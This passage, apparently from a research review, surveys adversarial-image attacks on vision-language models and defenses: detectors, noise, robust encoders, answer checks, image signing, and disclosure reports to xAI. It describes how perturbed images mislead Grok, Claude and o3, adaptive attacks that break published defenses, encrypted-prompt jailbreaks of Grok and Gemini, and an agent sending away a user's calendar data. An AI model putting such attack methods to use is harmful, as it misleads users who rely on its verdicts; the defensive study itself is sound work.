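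Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested a detector for adversarial images. It compares an image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, and checks whether the pattern of similarities looks normal and stays stable under small changes to the image. Its score is how often it would rate a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. On two collections of pictures, with one type of CLIP encoder, the detector scored 98% to 99.9% against three ordinary attacks. When the attacks also took the detector into account, it scored 77% to 86%.

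Even the better figures might not be good enough for a large service. In one of the ordinary tests, the detector caught 93% of altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. If one upload in a thousand were altered, a service would get more than 50 false alarms for every altered image it caught.

Adding random noise has had more mixed results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested it on the open model LLaVA, which failed almost completely on altered images without it. The noise moved the representation of an altered image back toward that of the original and had little effect on unaltered images. It helped substantially even when the attacker knew the defense used noise, but the protection did not hold against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access to the system. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the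 embeddings of CLIP models, reports some robustness even against adaptive attacks.

Past failures are a good reason to insist on adaptive tests. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers evaded ten detection methods in 2017, broke seven of nine defenses from a leading conference in 2018, and later broke another thirteen published between 2018 and 2020. A common flaw is that the defense only makes it harder to calculate which pixel changes would work. The usual attack then fails and the defense looks strong, but a better calculation can still find harmful changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a related problem in tests of cleaning methods that use an image generator, where incorrect calculations through the generator have distorted the results.

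Attackers' tests can be wrong too. An evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense for image classifiers, originally found almost no robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) showed that some of the evaluation's pixel changes were up to 20 times larger than the rules allowed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrected the error and still reduced the classifier's accuracy from 48% to 14% on a test with 100 categories and from 62% to 11% on one with ten. The note calls the remaining robustness "non-trivial". That is fair for the 100-category test, but 11% is barely better than guessing when there are only ten categories.

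For a closed model, a fully adaptive test may be too harsh, because outsiders can't calculate a perturbation through a defense they can't inspect. But they can keep trying, and Zhang and colleagues argue that even a defense that stopped 95% of attempts would not deter a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts resemble each other and so aren't independent.

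### Sturdier encoders

Instead of cleaning each image, developers can train the vision encoder on altered images so that it learns to represent them correctly. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) calls this training effective but expensive, and warns that it may not protect against every kind of attack.

Malik and colleagues compared how well several encoders in LLaVA resisted an attacker with full access to the model. The caption scores in the table measure how closely the model's captions match human-written ones, and higher is better. The other scores are the share of questions about images that the model answered correctly.

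| Version of LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, unaltered | Questions, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP encoder retrained on altered images | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on altered images at large scale | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, with the rest of the model also trained on altered images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

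The best versions lost little of their ordinary ability and gained a lot of protection, but the strongest attack still cut their caption scores by more than half. Training on altered images worked only with a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues used altered images to train the model with the ordinary encoder, its caption score on unaltered images fell to 54.8, and the attack still reduced its score to zero.

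These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, but most of the false verdicts and product recommendations described earlier required a particular misreading. In a smaller test with 25 pictures and three false captions for each, targeted attacks nearly always succeeded against the ordinary encoder, while the more robust versions largely resisted them. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also found that its models resisted targeted attacks, even with strong perturbations. These results are the most encouraging evidence for better perception as a defense, because the attacker had far more access than an outsider has to a closed model.

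However, a more robust encoder can weaken another barrier, the model's ability to read text in images. With one such encoder, accuracy on questions about text in unaltered images fell from 42.9% to 22.6%, so the model would be less likely to notice the name on a package. The two encoders with the best overall results kept most of this accuracy, scoring 39.0% and 42.3%.

All these specially trained models are open. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared such models with leading commercial ones that relied on extra reasoning, and found the commercial ones less robust to altered images. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), had found that more reasoning often protected o1-preview and o1-mini against a variety of attacks, with important exceptions. Altered images seem to be one of the exceptions. In *Get RICH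 or Die Scaling*, extra reasoning did not help Claude classify altered images when it had to rely on descriptions from a model that had misread them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy still misled OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 in 81% of attempts.

### Whether perception can become reliable

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable to the same basic attacks in the near future. They note that today's models still fail against ten-year-old techniques, and that the defenses that survive adaptive tests require substantial resources, reduce ordinary accuracy or cover only small changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are also pessimistic in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They say that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, so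 the two are not independent opinions.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder from scratch on altered images, using web-scale data. They report that robustness improved over earlier work by about 30% in captioning and 20% in answering questions about pictures, with fewer invented details and better reasoning. Their results and those of Malik and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that robustness must greatly reduce ordinary ability.

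The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Optimistic researchers measure improvement against limited pixel changes, while pessimists want protection that holds against whatever an attacker tries next. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models in which average robustness across many kinds of attack improved, but performance against the worst attack was worse than random guessing.

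Better perception could also help without being perfect. The reply about Ensemble Everything Everywhere notes that when attacks within the permitted limit fooled that defense, people often misread the altered images in similar ways. If an attacker can mislead the model only by changing what people see, the attacker loses the ordinary-looking picture that most of these deceptions need.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about whole systems than about models. A product can limit the harm from a misreading by shaping what the model says and does afterward and how much people rely on it.

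### Checks on the model's answer

The strongest safeguard at this stage is a rule that applies regardless of what the image shows, such as refusing to name people, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused inconsistently. Refusing to name people also doesn't prevent a model from misreading the image. In the test with the two portraits, Claude declined to identify anyone but still judged the altered copy to be a different person.

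Longer answers can reveal how the model identified an image. Grok's long answer to an open question about the altered picture of Tylenol named the acne drug, which would surprise anyone who could see the Tylenol box. A one-sentence answer gave the same false warning without naming the drug. Zhang and colleagues suggest having models spell out their reasoning, and an assistant could start by stating what it identified in the picture. This helps only people who can recognize the object themselves. Someone who doesn't know what a death cap looks like would learn little from an assistant identifying it as an edible mushroom.

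Asking again may not help much either. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) proposes rewording a question in several ways, splitting it into parts and combining the answers, and reports consistent gains against various attacks. But when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked for a description in four different ways, the attack success rate on each of three closed models changed by at most three percentage points. Rewording a question doesn't correct how the encoder reads the image, though more specific questions might reveal contradictions.

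Warning the model is not enough either. Malik and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that the image might be altered, or that it definitely was, but this helped only marginally with an ordinary encoder. Warnings did reduce attacks with readable text, but those attacks are a different problem because the model reads the image correctly.

An outside check can fail in the same way as the model. When Zhang and colleagues entered an altered photograph of Donald Trump into Google's reverse image search, it returned results about Elon Musk, although it identified Trump in the original. Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results for the altered photograph of Ted Bundy. An agent that checked its answer this way could find support for its mistake. A second AI model may share the weakness, as most did with the altered image of the acne drug. Searching for a printed name instead of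 the picture avoids the problem.

Agents can also do harm without anyone believing a false answer, so a service may require a person's approval before an agent buys, sends or deletes something. Approval would work well against an action nobody requested, such as the email that sent away a user's calendar data, but it is less certain to catch a misreading. If a shopping agent mistakes a cheap watch for a luxury one, the user is approving a purchase they asked for, and the agent can give a plausible reason for it. To notice the mistake, the user would need information from outside the picture, such as the maker's name.

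### When people rely on the answer

Proof of where a picture came from could expose an alteration that both the model and the user missed. Zhang and colleagues point to cryptographic checks that tie a picture to the phone or camera that took it. In a simple version, the device signs the picture with a secret key, and anyone can check whether the pixels still match the signature. A perturbation changes the pixels, so the check fails. Cropping or compression would also make it fail, but some proposed systems can verify that a picture has undergone only permitted edits.

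Zhang and colleagues call this a hypothetical solution. Its effectiveness depends largely on how a platform treats unsigned pictures. If most harmless pictures are unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering. A shopping site could require signed photographs from its sellers more easily than a social network could require them from all its users.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that platforms label AI verdicts as possibly manipulated, limit how widely those verdicts spread, and help retractions reach people. They did not test any of these measures. A label on every verdict wouldn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. A retraction depends on someone noticing the error and has to reach the people who saw the original answer. Limiting the reach of replies might make little difference on X, where few people see Grok's replies.

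### Developers' responses and use outside research

Zhang and colleagues sent a report to xAI on February 3, 2026, because they considered Grok on X the most prominent product affected, but they got no reply. Their paper mentions no report to the other companies, so it doesn't show how those companies would have responded.

The security company Adversa AI had a similar experience when it contacted xAI on June 3, 2026, about an unrelated attack on Grok that used encrypted text. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reports that Adversa received no response, while Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* reports an acknowledgment and then nothing further. The attack still worked shortly before publication. Adversa could not report a related attack on Gemini to Google because Google's disclosure program excludes jailbreaks. It is unclear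 whether the program would accept reports of altered images, which mislead a model without breaking its safety training.

Zhang and colleagues tested live products, including Grok on X, but with images they had altered themselves. They report no confirmed case of anyone using a computed perturbation against a closed multimodal model outside research, and discuss attacks "in the wild" only as a possibility. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because the picture looks ordinary and the question and answer would look normal in the operator's records. Attackers may also have had little reason to try while simpler tricks work.
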